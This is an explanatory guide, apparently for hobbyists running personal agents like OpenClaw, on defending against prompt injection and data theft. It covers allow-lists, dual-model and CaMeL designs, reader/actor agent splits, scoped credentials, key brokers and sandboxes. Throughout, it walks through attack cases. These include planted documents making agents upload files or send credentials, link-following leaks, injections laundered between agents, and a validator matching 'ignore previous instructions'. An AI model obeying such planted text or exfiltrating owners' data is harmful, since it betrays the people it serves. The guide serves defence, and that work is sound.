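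In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison agreed with Rehberger that unattended coding agents need a sandbox and restricted network access. The 720 failed attempts are good evidence that auto mode stops many attacks, but Rehberger's result shows that an owner can't rely on it to stop all of them.

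Fixed rules also work when the harmful instruction comes from the owner. In a February 2026 Anthropic test, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Little marked the request as suspicious, since it came from the user, but blocking the connection or access to the credentials would have stopped the transfer. Hobbyists often paste instructions that someone else wrote, and joining Moltbook starts with such a message.

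### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that uses fixed rules to restrict outbound communication. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations, and the company started extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. In terms of the Rule of Two, it lets ChatGPT keep access to untrusted content and private data but removes most ways to send data or make changes.

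The main restriction is on browsing. ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves the company's network. If a malicious page contains instructions to put private data in a web address, the model may still follow them, but the attacker's server never receives that address.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists further restrictions. ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, and code it writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, can't use the network. Deep research, which produces long reports from many sources, and agent mode, which carries out tasks in a browser, are unavailable. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to outside services and actions that change things in connected apps when either conflicts with its protections.

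With these restrictions, search results can be out of date or missing, and the user loses the features that make ChatGPT most like a personal agent. In February, OpenAI said the setting was meant for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives, and that most people did not need it. Users can turn it off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient but also lets them remove the protection just when a task involves outside services.

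Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Injections can still arrive in stored web pages or uploaded files and make an answer wrong. OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't leak, because apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques could still expose it.

OpenAI advises administrators in organisations against enabling an action that changes something in an app unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the change. A hobbyist can apply the same test. Creating a private calendar entry with no guests passes, but posting on Moltbook fails because anyone can read the post.

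Willison approved of the design because it does not depend on an AI system that an attacker could also manipulate. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

OpenAI can offer this as a single switch because it controls the connection between ChatGPT and the internet. An OpenClaw owner has to restrict each route separately, including the mail tool, the browser, the shell and any skill that contacts an outside service.

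### Leaks through permitted destinations

Cutting off the network entirely is often too strict, so many products use an allow-list of destinations. Data can still leak if an attacker finds a way to receive it through one of them.

This happened to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, in January 2026. Two days after its release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a malicious document could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work, without checking whose account would receive the files. PromptArmor said the underlying flaw was already known.

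Anthropic fixed this by adding a checkpoint that accepts only requests carrying the credentials of the user's own session. The company now describes an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", because it permits everything the agent can do at that destination. For the example agent, permission to contact the mail provider could allow it to email anyone.

Lists of allowed destinations can also include unsafe ones. In November 2025, researchers found that the default list in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a public service where anyone can record incoming requests. In September 2025, researchers found that Salesforce's agent could still load images from a domain whose registration had expired. They registered the domain and received customer data there. According to Willison, Salesforce corrected its list and added a check on the links its agent produces.

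A site on the trusted list can also redirect a request to an untrusted one. A very strict list produces frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. ChatGPT can automatically open an address that OpenAI's web crawler has already found on the public web, since such an address is unlikely to contain a user's private data. For any other address, the software directs the agent to find another source or requires the user's approval.

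Anthropic adopted a similar rule for Claude's web fetch tool. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, Claude could fetch a page only if its address came from the user, from search results or from a page the tool had already fetched. The documentation warned that some risk remained and suggested limiting the tool to known domains, or turning it off, where data theft was a concern.

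*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, July 2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got around this rule. Claude opened only addresses it was allowed to open, but the links it followed on a malicious site could reveal private information to the site's operator. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This closed the leak, but Claude can no longer follow a link from one page to the next unless the address also comes from the user or a search.

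A network rule also protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass its network controls.

These failures are easier to fix than a model's errors of judgement, because each had a specific cause that the developer could remove. They also show that a list of allowed destinations isn't enough on its own. A simple rule that lets the example agent reach its mail provider can't allow saving drafts while blocking sending emails, so the owner also has to limit what the agent's login permits there.

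## Splitting the work between agents with different permissions

An owner who wants to keep all three capabilities can divide them between agents. One agent reads emails or forum posts and has no tools that could do harm. A second agent can send messages and change things but never sees the original text. Ordinary software checks a few fields from the first agent and passes them to the second. If the check keeps planted instructions out, each agent stays within Meta's Rule of Two.

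### A privileged model and a quarantined model

Willison (2023) proposed an early version of the split in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model with tools takes the user's requests, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted content. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes text between the two models.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and notifies the privileged model only that it is ready, so the model with access to the tools never reads the email's text. The privileged model then writes "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

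Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories, such as "urgent" and "not urgent", because the controller can check the answer before passing it on. It cannot check a free-text summary this way, and the summary may repeat the planted instruction. Willison called the whole solution "pretty bad" because it is hard to build and one mistake that lets text through undoes the protection.

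### The reader-and-actor experiment

In March 2026, Cheng and Tsao tested a simpler split in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of the challenge's 461,640 submissions, they kept the 41,173 that had succeeded in its first phase, then removed duplicates, which left 22,899.

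They first ran all of these against a single OpenClaw agent using gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 649 times (2.83%). They then tried those 649 on three defended versions.

In the two-agent versions, the reader's only tool stored a summary of the email. The actor could fetch that summary, send email and store a result, but it never received the email itself. In the full version, the reader also had to write its summary in JSON, a format that a program can check, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items.

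| Version | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 of 649 | 100% |
| One agent, JSON summary | 92 of 649 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, no JSON | 2 of 649 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 of 649 | 0% |

Most of the protection came from separating the agents. An email could still manipulate the agent that read it, but that agent had no tool for sending anything. In the version that used JSON alone, the agent that read the attack also had the sending tool. That version did worst when the attacker wanted budget figures from the mailbox, leaking them in 49 of 173 attempts. Neither two-agent version leaked any.

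The top row shows 100% because Cheng and Tsao chose attacks that had already succeeded without any defence. A model's output varies between runs, so some of the 649 might have failed on a second try, and the improvement may be slightly overstated. This variation is very unlikely to explain a fall from 649 successes to two. But the difference between two and zero is too small to show that JSON adds anything once the agents are separate. Zero successes in 649 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%.

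### Why most injections still reached the summaries

In the full version, 63.7% of the injections still got into the reader's summaries. The body summary and action items were free text, and a reader that lists the requests in an email may include the attacker's request.

Cheng and Tsao had written a validator to catch this. It searched each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". During the experiment it only recorded what it found and let every summary through, so they could measure the leak. The actor therefore received many of the injections, but it did not act on them. Cheng and Tsao attribute this to the summaries, which removed the persuasive writing around each demand. If so, the zero depends on how one model responded to these particular summaries as well as on the missing tool.

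Blocking the flagged summaries would add protection, but it would also block legitimate messages, such as a dentist's email that gives a new email address for bookings.

The challenge's entrants were also trying to beat older models, not this defence, so they had no reason to write an email whose summary would mislead a second agent. An attacker who knew the design might make the harmful request look like an ordinary errand, so that an accurate summary would include it as an action item. The reader agent would still be unable to send email, but the actor might carry out the request. Cheng and Tsao did not test such attacks, so their result does not show how often this would happen.

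### How CaMeL tracks data

In Willison's design, a planted instruction could still change the data that the privileged model uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model never reads the instruction, but it still sends the document to the attacker.

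Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) closes this gap with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. If the example agent's owner asked it to find the dentist's address in the last email and request an appointment, CaMeL would take these steps:

1. The privileged model sees the owner's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends a message to it.
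2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email as a variable and does not show it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. Its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe, a label records where a value came from and who may read it. The address came out of an untrusted email, so it is untrusted too.
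5. Before the program sends the message, a policy checks the labels. If the address is not one the owner already trusts, the interpreter can refuse to send or ask the owner.

A planted instruction in the email can change the address, which the policy catches, but it cannot add a step to the program. Since extracting an address is easier than planning, the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the owner's computer. The company that hosts the privileged model then never receives the emails.

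The method works best when the request already determines the steps. In a typical heartbeat task, such as "deal with anything urgent in my inbox", the steps depend on emails from strangers. The model can write branches into the program for predictable cases, such as flagging a message or drafting a reply. But the program cannot add an unforeseen action after reading a message, and the same restriction prevents an attacker's email from adding one.

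### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared the two using GPT-4o on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

It also completes fewer tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models on industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because a tool's result required a step that the program did not contain.

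Those runs used no policies on where data could go, so they left out the fifth step. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, turned the policies on for AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL then blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as without the policies. Many of the tasks require acting on untrusted data, which a strict policy forbids. A looser policy would permit more of them, but the owner would have to write and maintain it. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, wrote that he struggles with such policies.

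Garby and colleagues also found a flaw in CaMeL's labels. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it because of secret data. If the secret data causes the program to leave the variable unchanged, the variable stays marked as public, even though its value now reveals the secret.

How much security an owner gains depends on the model. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. An owner with a current model would therefore mainly gain protection against attacks that are not in the benchmark.

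### Implementations from 2026

In January 2026, Willison called CaMeL the most promising direction for a safe personal agent but had not yet seen a convincing implementation. Researchers have since built several related systems.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can reject a program if any path through it would message an untrusted recipient, and show the model that path so it can write a better program. This avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step. Because CaMeLoT only approximates loops, it may reject some safe programs.

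Garby and colleagues built an agent that tracks data labels, and they used a proof checker to prove that the tracking is correct. The agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with policies enabled, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. It does better partly because its programs can explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable, but both successful attacks used that exception.

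*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps most private data away from the model. When the agent reads an invoice, a gateway stores it and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. The model can propose sending the invoice to someone, but a separate program sends it, and only if the request exactly matches what a policy approved. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, attack success fell from 31.48% to 0.64%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

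Google has built a related design into Chrome's browsing agent and says CaMeL and the dual-model pattern partly inspired it. A second Gemini model compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. According to Google Cloud, this model receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. The veto still depends on a model's judgement, whereas CaMeL's policies are fixed rules.

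A hobbyist cannot simply add the research systems to OpenClaw and turn them on. Peters-Gill et al. and Ma and Schmid have published their code, but mainly for running benchmarks. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 OpenClaw-like projects with a short description of each. Several descriptions mention sandboxes or multiple agents, but none mentions tracking where data came from.

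### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Protecting each agent separately is not enough if they pass text to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL. The user asked the agents to send a summary of some job applications to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A coordinating agent got the applications from a database agent and had them summarised. It then sent a notification agent the message "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary.

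Someone had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the coordinator treated that instruction as data, but the notification agent took everything the coordinator sent as its user's request. It wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applications to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

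The proposed remedy splits each message between agents into an instruction, which may contain nothing derived from a tool's output, and data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. This stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded in the benchmark, but reduced success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

A home-made split can easily repeat the mistake. If a script starts the example agent with "Here is today's Moltbook summary" and pastes in whatever the forum agent wrote, the example agent receives the forum's text as part of its instructions.

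### Patterns a hobbyist could build

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current kinds of language model, and recommend building agents for particular jobs.

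"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six patterns, including Willison's dual-model design and CaMeL's use of a program. A hobbyist could build the other four with a small script around the model.

| Pattern | How the example agent could use it | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches the owner's message to one of a few fixed commands, such as "show today's calendar", and never sees the result | Nothing through the calendar's contents |
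| Plan-then-execute | Asked to email today's schedule to the owner's partner, the agent commits to reading the calendar and emailing that one person | Use a calendar invitation to change the text of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and answers only yes or no to "Is this an invoice?", and a script collects the results | Get their own email counted as an invoice |
| Context minimisation | The model turns a request into a search, and the script deletes the request before the model writes up the results | Influence the search, if the owner pasted the attacker's text into the request |

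Map-reduce suits the heartbeat's check for urgent mail. Each email gets its own reader, which can answer only "urgent" or "not urgent", and the script sends the owner a list of the urgent ones. An attacker can get an email onto the list, but anyone can do that by writing an email that sounds urgent. The attacker can't affect how the script treats other emails.

Plan-then-execute is a poor fit for the shell. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that commits to using only two ordinary commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

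Drafting replies is also hard to secure. Even a quarantined model with no tools can produce a draft with private data hidden in invisible characters. The owner could miss them even after reading the draft carefully before sending it.

### The example agent as two agents

The owner can apply the split to Moltbook by moving the forum visits to a second agent. This forum agent has a Moltbook key but no access to the mailbox, the calendar or the owner's files. The owner removes the Moltbook skill and the heartbeat item from the original agent, which becomes the assistant. The owner must also block the forum agent's session tools or sandbox that agent, because otherwise OpenClaw's defaults let it read the assistant's conversations.

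Every four hours, a script fetches the latest posts and numbers them. The forum agent reads them and writes a note about each one that might interest the owner. A note has four fields:

- **Post:** a number from the script's list
- **Category:** skill tip, security warning, event or question
- **Date:** a calendar date, or nothing
- **Relevance:** a whole number from 1 to 5

The script discards any note that contains anything else. The assistant might receive "post 12, event, 14 December, relevance 4" and mention it in the owner's morning summary. The script adds the link itself, so the forum agent cannot supply a web address. It can also insert the post's title after the assistant has finished writing, as Willison's controller would.

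Someone who took over the forum agent completely, through a post or through Moltbook's own instructions, could make it publish spam but could not pass instructions to the assistant. The assistant receives only the category, the date and the score, and none of these fields has room for an instruction. The drawback for the owner is that the assistant can't discuss what is on the forum.

Messages from the assistant to the forum agent also need care. If the assistant can send written questions, an instruction planted in an email could make it include private data in one, and the forum agent might post it. The owner could limit the assistant to choosing from a list of topics, but its choices can still encode private data. Five choices from a list of 16 topics allow 1,048,576 sequences, enough to convey any six-digit login code. Garby and colleagues describe a similar leak in CaMeL, where an attacker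 could learn a secret one bit at a time from whether each attempt was blocked. It is safer to let notes travel only from the forum agent to the assistant.

This arrangement protects against Moltbook, but the assistant still reads strangers' emails and can send replies, so it still has the whole trifecta. The owner can restrict the assistant to drafting replies or have a separate agent read the mailbox. For the dentist appointment, that agent could return the proposed date and time, and the assistant could check the calendar and send a standard reply. If the practice asked which tooth hurt, the agent's output would have no field for the question, and the owner would have to read the email.

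### False facts in valid fields

A script can check that a field contains a date, but not that the date is correct. Someone posing as the dental practice could propose a false time, and the assistant might give up the real appointment to accept it.

On the forum, an attacker could get a malicious post labelled "security warning, relevance 5", and the assistant would put it at the top of the morning summary. The owner, who has learned to trust that summary, might open the post and paste its supposed fix into the terminal. Many of the malicious ClawHub skills worked this way, except that here the owner's assistant would be recommending the post.

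Tracking where data came from does not solve this problem. In the two attacks that beat Garby and colleagues' agent, the user asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. They note that other systems of this kind have trouble with similar cases. A label can mark the payment details as untrusted, but the user has asked the agent to act on them.

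False data can also lead the assistant to choose the wrong action from those the owner has allowed. If the assistant is told to disable any skill that a security warning mentions, a false warning can make it disable a useful skill. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports a similar attack. An advertisement imitated a cookie pop-up, and the agent responded to it as a real one. Checking the page's underlying code caught some of these advertisements but missed others.

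The owner therefore has to decide what the assistant may do based only on a note. A sensible limit is whatever the owner would let an anonymous stranger make the assistant do, such as add a line to the morning summary.

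## Giving the agent its own limited accounts and keys

Dividing the work between two agents achieves little if both sign in as the owner. If the forum agent has a login for the owner's mailbox, an attacker who takes over that agent can read the owner's mail, even if a script carefully checks the agent's notes. Each agent therefore needs its own scoped credential, a key or token that permits only named actions on named resources, often for a limited time.

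### How an agent signs in

An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request. The service looks up the key and allows any action assigned to it, so anyone who copies the key gets the same rights.

OAuth lets an owner give a program access to an account without handing over the password. The owner signs in on the service's own page, reads the permissions the program requests and approves them. The service then issues an access token, which works like a temporary key, and often a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens. Google's access tokens last about an hour, but a thief who also has the refresh token can keep getting new ones until the owner withdraws permission.

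When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie and treats every request that carries it as coming from that person. An agent controlling the browser can therefore act as the owner without the password or the code from the owner's phone. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the hijacking of signed-in sessions among the attacks on OpenClaw's browser tool.

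An agent that uses its owner's logged-in session on a website has nearly all the owner's rights there, because the site cannot distinguish the agent's clicks from the owner's. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that on the computer itself, an OpenClaw agent similarly inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it.

### Separate accounts for the agent

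1Password, a password manager company, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and then "got spooked by how much it could touch". The customer moved it to a separate computer and gave the agent its own email address and password-manager account, as an employer would for a new hire.

The example agent's owner could do the same with email by giving the agent a new mailbox and setting a filter to forward it messages from the dental practice and a few other senders. Password-reset emails stay in the owner's mailbox, so the agent can't forward them even if instructed to. A forwarded email can still contain a planted instruction, but the agent can search only the mail the owner chose to share. The drawbacks are that the dentist's receptionist gets replies from an unfamiliar address, and the owner has to update the filter for each new sender.

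The owner can share their calendar with the agent's account. Google Calendar's lowest sharing level shows only when the owner is busy, which is enough for the agent to suggest appointment times. It also hides the titles and descriptions of invitations, where a stranger could plant instructions for the agent.

OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* recommends giving the agent a separate browser profile, which OpenClaw does by default. It also recommends turning off password managers and synchronisation in that profile, because they could bring in the owner's logins.

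Separate accounts also make mistakes easier to trace, because each service's records show whether the owner or the agent acted. But some services don't offer a suitable second account. Banks rarely give customers another login with fewer rights, and IMDA advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions.

### The narrowest permission a service offers

If the agent has to use the owner's own mailbox, the owner can still limit its OAuth permission. These are Gmail's main levels:

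| Gmail permission | What it allows | What a planted instruction could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | See senders, subjects and labels, but not the text | Reveal who writes to the owner and about what |
| `gmail.readonly` | Read every message | Find a password-reset link and leak it through another tool |
| `gmail.send` | Send, but not read | Send fraudulent messages in the owner's name |
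| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send | The same, and change the owner's drafts |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, send, label and move to the bin | Forward private mail and hide the evidence |
| `https://mail.google.com/` | All of this, and delete permanently | Destroy the mailbox |

None of these levels allows drafting without sending. If the owner grants `gmail.compose` to the drafts-only version of the example agent so that it can save drafts, it can also send them. The safer choice is `gmail.readonly`, with the agent writing its drafts in a text file for the owner to copy. Gmail's reading permissions also cover the whole mailbox, so the owner cannot limit the agent to one label or sender.

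Some mail programs connect with an app password instead, a code Google generates for software that does not use OAuth. App passwords have no permission levels, so any software that has one can read, send and delete mail.

GitHub's tokens are more precise, but they have a similar gap. Suppose the owner wants the agent to suggest improvements to a hobby program through pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to accept. GitHub can issue a token for a single project, with an expiry date and separate permissions for different kinds of action. The agent needs permission to write to the project's files in order to upload its proposed change there, but the same permission lets it change the main version directly unless the owner has set a rule against that.

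A separate account solves this problem for a public project. Anyone on GitHub can copy a public project, edit the copy and open a pull request, so the agent's account needs no rights over the original. Only the owner's account can accept the change.

IMDA notes that an owner can restrict an agent only as far as each application allows, and that standard methods for giving agents fine-grained permissions are still in development.

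### Expiry and spending limits

An expiry date limits how long a stolen or forgotten credential stays useful, but it also causes interruptions. When an owner connects an agent to Gmail through a personal Google app that is still in testing mode, Google ends the permission after seven days and the owner has to approve it again. An agent that works overnight may stop checking mail until the owner does, so owners have a reason to choose the longest period available.

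Any key that costs money to use should have a spending limit, including the one for the language model. An owner who prepays $20 and turns off automatic top-ups will lose about $20 at most to a thief or to an agent stuck in a loop. Some services only send a warning email when spending reaches the "limit", so the owner should check whether the service stops further spending. For purchases, a virtual payment card with a low cap also limits losses.

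### Keeping keys out of the agent's reach

Even a narrow key is easy to steal if the agent can read it. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that OpenClaw kept every API key in one unencrypted file, which every skill could read and which the ClawHavoc skills targeted. Auth0 sells login services, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the weather skill that Koi found did steal keys from such a file. Keys also leaked without any malicious skill. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found OpenClaw control panels that their owners had accidentally exposed to the internet, with API keys, OAuth tokens and full conversation histories inside.

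A key broker is a program that holds the real key and adds it to a request after the request has left the agent. OpenClaw now includes one, which is off by default. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes how it works:

1. The owner saves a key as a protected secret and names the exact web hosts that may receive it, such as `api.openai.com`.
2. When the agent runs a shell command, the command gets a placeholder instead of the key.
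3. The command sends its request, containing the placeholder, to the broker.
4. The broker checks the destination. If it is on the key's list, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. Otherwise, it refuses.

If an attacker plants an instruction to publish the agent's OpenAI key on Moltbook, the agent has only the placeholder to send, and the broker refuses to forward it. The agent can also ask its owner for a new key through a masked prompt, so the key never appears in the chat or the transcript.

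The broker works only for commands that run directly on the gateway's computer. Commands in OpenClaw's sandbox cannot use the protected keys, so an owner has to choose between the broker and the sandbox for a given command. Outside the sandbox, the agent's shell can read the owner's files. OpenClaw's *Secrets* says that the store is an ordinary database file with restricted permissions, that the sandbox is meant to keep the agent away from files, and that owners who need stronger protection should use an external vault.

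Hermes, another personal agent, has a broker designed for use with a sandbox. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a container that holds only stand-in tokens and a program outside it that adds the real keys to outgoing requests.

OpenClaw's broker also checks only the host, so it has the same weakness as an allow-list of destinations and cannot block a Gmail token from sending drafts while allowing it to save them. A permitted service could also expose the key to the agent by including it in a reply.

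### A tested way to revoke access

The owner should learn how to cancel each credential, and try it once, before an emergency. For Gmail, the owner can remove the agent's access in the Google account's settings and then ask the agent to read the inbox, which should fail. Deleting the token from OpenClaw is not enough, because a thief's copy would still work. For a browser session, the owner has to sign out on the website, since closing the window leaves the cookie valid.

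With the broker, a command already running in the background keeps its original keys until it ends, so the owner also has to stop that command. IMDA recommends replacing credentials regularly, and immediately if the agent behaves oddly or one of its skills turns out to be malicious. It also recommends keeping the controls for stopping an agent where the agent cannot change them. If the agent's own account can manage its permissions, a planted instruction could make the agent restore permissions the owner has removed.

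### The Moltbook database exposure

An owner who follows all of this advice can still lose a key if the service that issued it is careless. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how this happened to every agent on the forum.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. Sites that use Supabase commonly include a public key in the code of their web pages. The key is harmless if the site has turned on row-level security, a set of rules about which records each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not turned it on, and when Wiz's researchers used the key to request agents' names and API keys, the database returned them.

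The database had about 4.75 million exposed records, including:

- API keys for 1.5 million registered agents, and the codes for claiming their accounts
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI keys

An outsider with an agent's Moltbook key could post, comment and send messages as that agent. The key did not give access to the owner's mailbox or computer, but O'Reilly, who found the exposure independently, described an indirect route in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*. An attacker could use the key to put instructions in the agent's posting history. If the agent later read those posts and trusted them as its own words, it might follow the instructions using whatever tools its owner had given it.

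Moltbook fixed the problem in four rounds. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026, and by 00:13 Moltbook had closed the tables containing keys, owners' details and private messages. At 00:31, Wiz found that it could still edit any post, and changed one to prove it. Moltbook blocked this 13 minutes later. Wiz then found more exposed tables, which Moltbook closed at 01:00, just under three hours after the first report.

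These repairs kept new visitors out of the database, but they did not cancel any keys someone had already copied. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that replacing every key would lock out the agents, because Moltbook had no way to send them new ones unless it had recorded a contact for each owner. He assumed Moltbook had not replaced the keys. But the news site 404 Media reported that Moltbook temporarily went offline and reset all of them. Wiz's timeline does not include a reset.

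Moltbook could not cancel the OpenAI keys in the private messages because OpenAI had issued them. Their owners had to find out about the leak and cancel the keys themselves. A spending limit would have capped the cost in the meantime, and an agent with only a broker's placeholder would have had no working key to share.

### Tokens for a single task

A task-bound token would further reduce the damage from such a leak, because it covers one task and stops working when the task ends. Kirk, who works for the identity company Okta, recommends that an intermediary issue agents short-lived, tightly scoped tokens on behalf of a real user, with a record of every grant and action. IMDA also recommends combining short-lived tokens with a broker, and says the tokens should stop working after use.

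For the dentist appointment, such a token might allow the agent to read messages from the practice and send one reply to the practice's address within the next ten minutes. If an attacker instructed the agent to forward password-reset emails, the agent could not read those emails or write to the attacker.

Gmail has no permission this specific. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, provides a standard format for detailed permissions, such as one payment of a stated amount to a stated account. Each service has to choose to support it, though. Until Gmail does, a broker would have to hold a broad Gmail token and check the action and recipient of each request itself.

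OpenClaw would also need to turn the owner's request into a list of permissions before the agent reads any outside text. Otherwise, a planted instruction could influence which permissions the agent asks for. As with CaMeL, this is hard for open-ended heartbeat tasks, where the recipient isn't specified in advance.

OpenClaw's broker already gives each command a separate random password and cancels it when the command finishes, fails or times out. OpenClaw also lets official plugins start a setup job with access to only the keys selected for it. These grants limit which keys a job can use and where it can send them, but not which actions it can request from the service.

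### Misuse of a permitted action

A scoped credential limits the damage an agent can do, but it allows the same requests whether they come from the owner or an attacker. OpenClaw acknowledges that hiding a key from the agent does not "prevent misuse of an authorized service". An agent with only `gmail.send` can still email a fake invoice to any address it has seen. The broker will add the real token to the request, and Gmail will record an ordinary message from an authorised program.

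Even the token for the dentist appointment can be misused. Someone who has taken over the practice's email account can ask for the patient's date of birth and insurance number "to confirm the new time". The agent may have both in its memory files, and the token allows it to send them.

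## Running the agent in a container or on a separate machine

Scoped credentials limit what the agent can do at online services, but not what it can do on the computer where it runs. With OpenClaw's default settings, the example agent's shell can open, change or delete any file that its owner's login can. A planted instruction could make the agent look for the patient's insurance number in a scanned letter, even if the number isn't in the agent's memory files. Isolation puts such files out of the agent's reach. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide to Claude Code, isolation matters most when an agent runs unattended or with fewer permission prompts, which is how most hobbyists run personal agents.

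### What each kind of isolation separates

To open a file or connect to a network, a program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally checks which user account the program runs under, so an agent that the owner starts gets the owner's rights.

In a kernel sandbox, the agent runs on the ordinary system, but the kernel adds a second check and refuses any request outside a list of permitted folders or connections. Linux provides this through Landlock, and macOS through Seatbelt. Any program the agent starts inherits the limits, so the agent cannot avoid them by writing a script.

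A container gives a program a separate set of files, processes and network connections. Docker, the container software that OpenClaw uses, does this with a Linux kernel feature called namespaces. The owner's documents are not in the container unless the owner puts them there. Containers share the host machine's kernel, though, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape.

A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel and disk. A program that takes over that kernel still has to find a flaw in the simulation software to reach the real computer. The simulation takes extra memory and disk space. Running the agent on a spare computer separates the hardware as well.

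| Isolation | What it protects from the agent | What the agent can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel sandbox | Files, and sometimes connections, outside the permitted list | Permitted folders and the shared kernel |
| Container | The computer's files and other programs | Folders the owner adds, and the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | The computer's files, programs and kernel | Folders the owner shares, and usually the home network |
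| Spare computer | Everything stored only on the main computer | The home network and any account the agent signs in to |

All four protect a computer, but an agent with a token for the owner's mailbox and an internet connection can still read and send the owner's mail from inside any of them.

### OpenClaw's own sandbox

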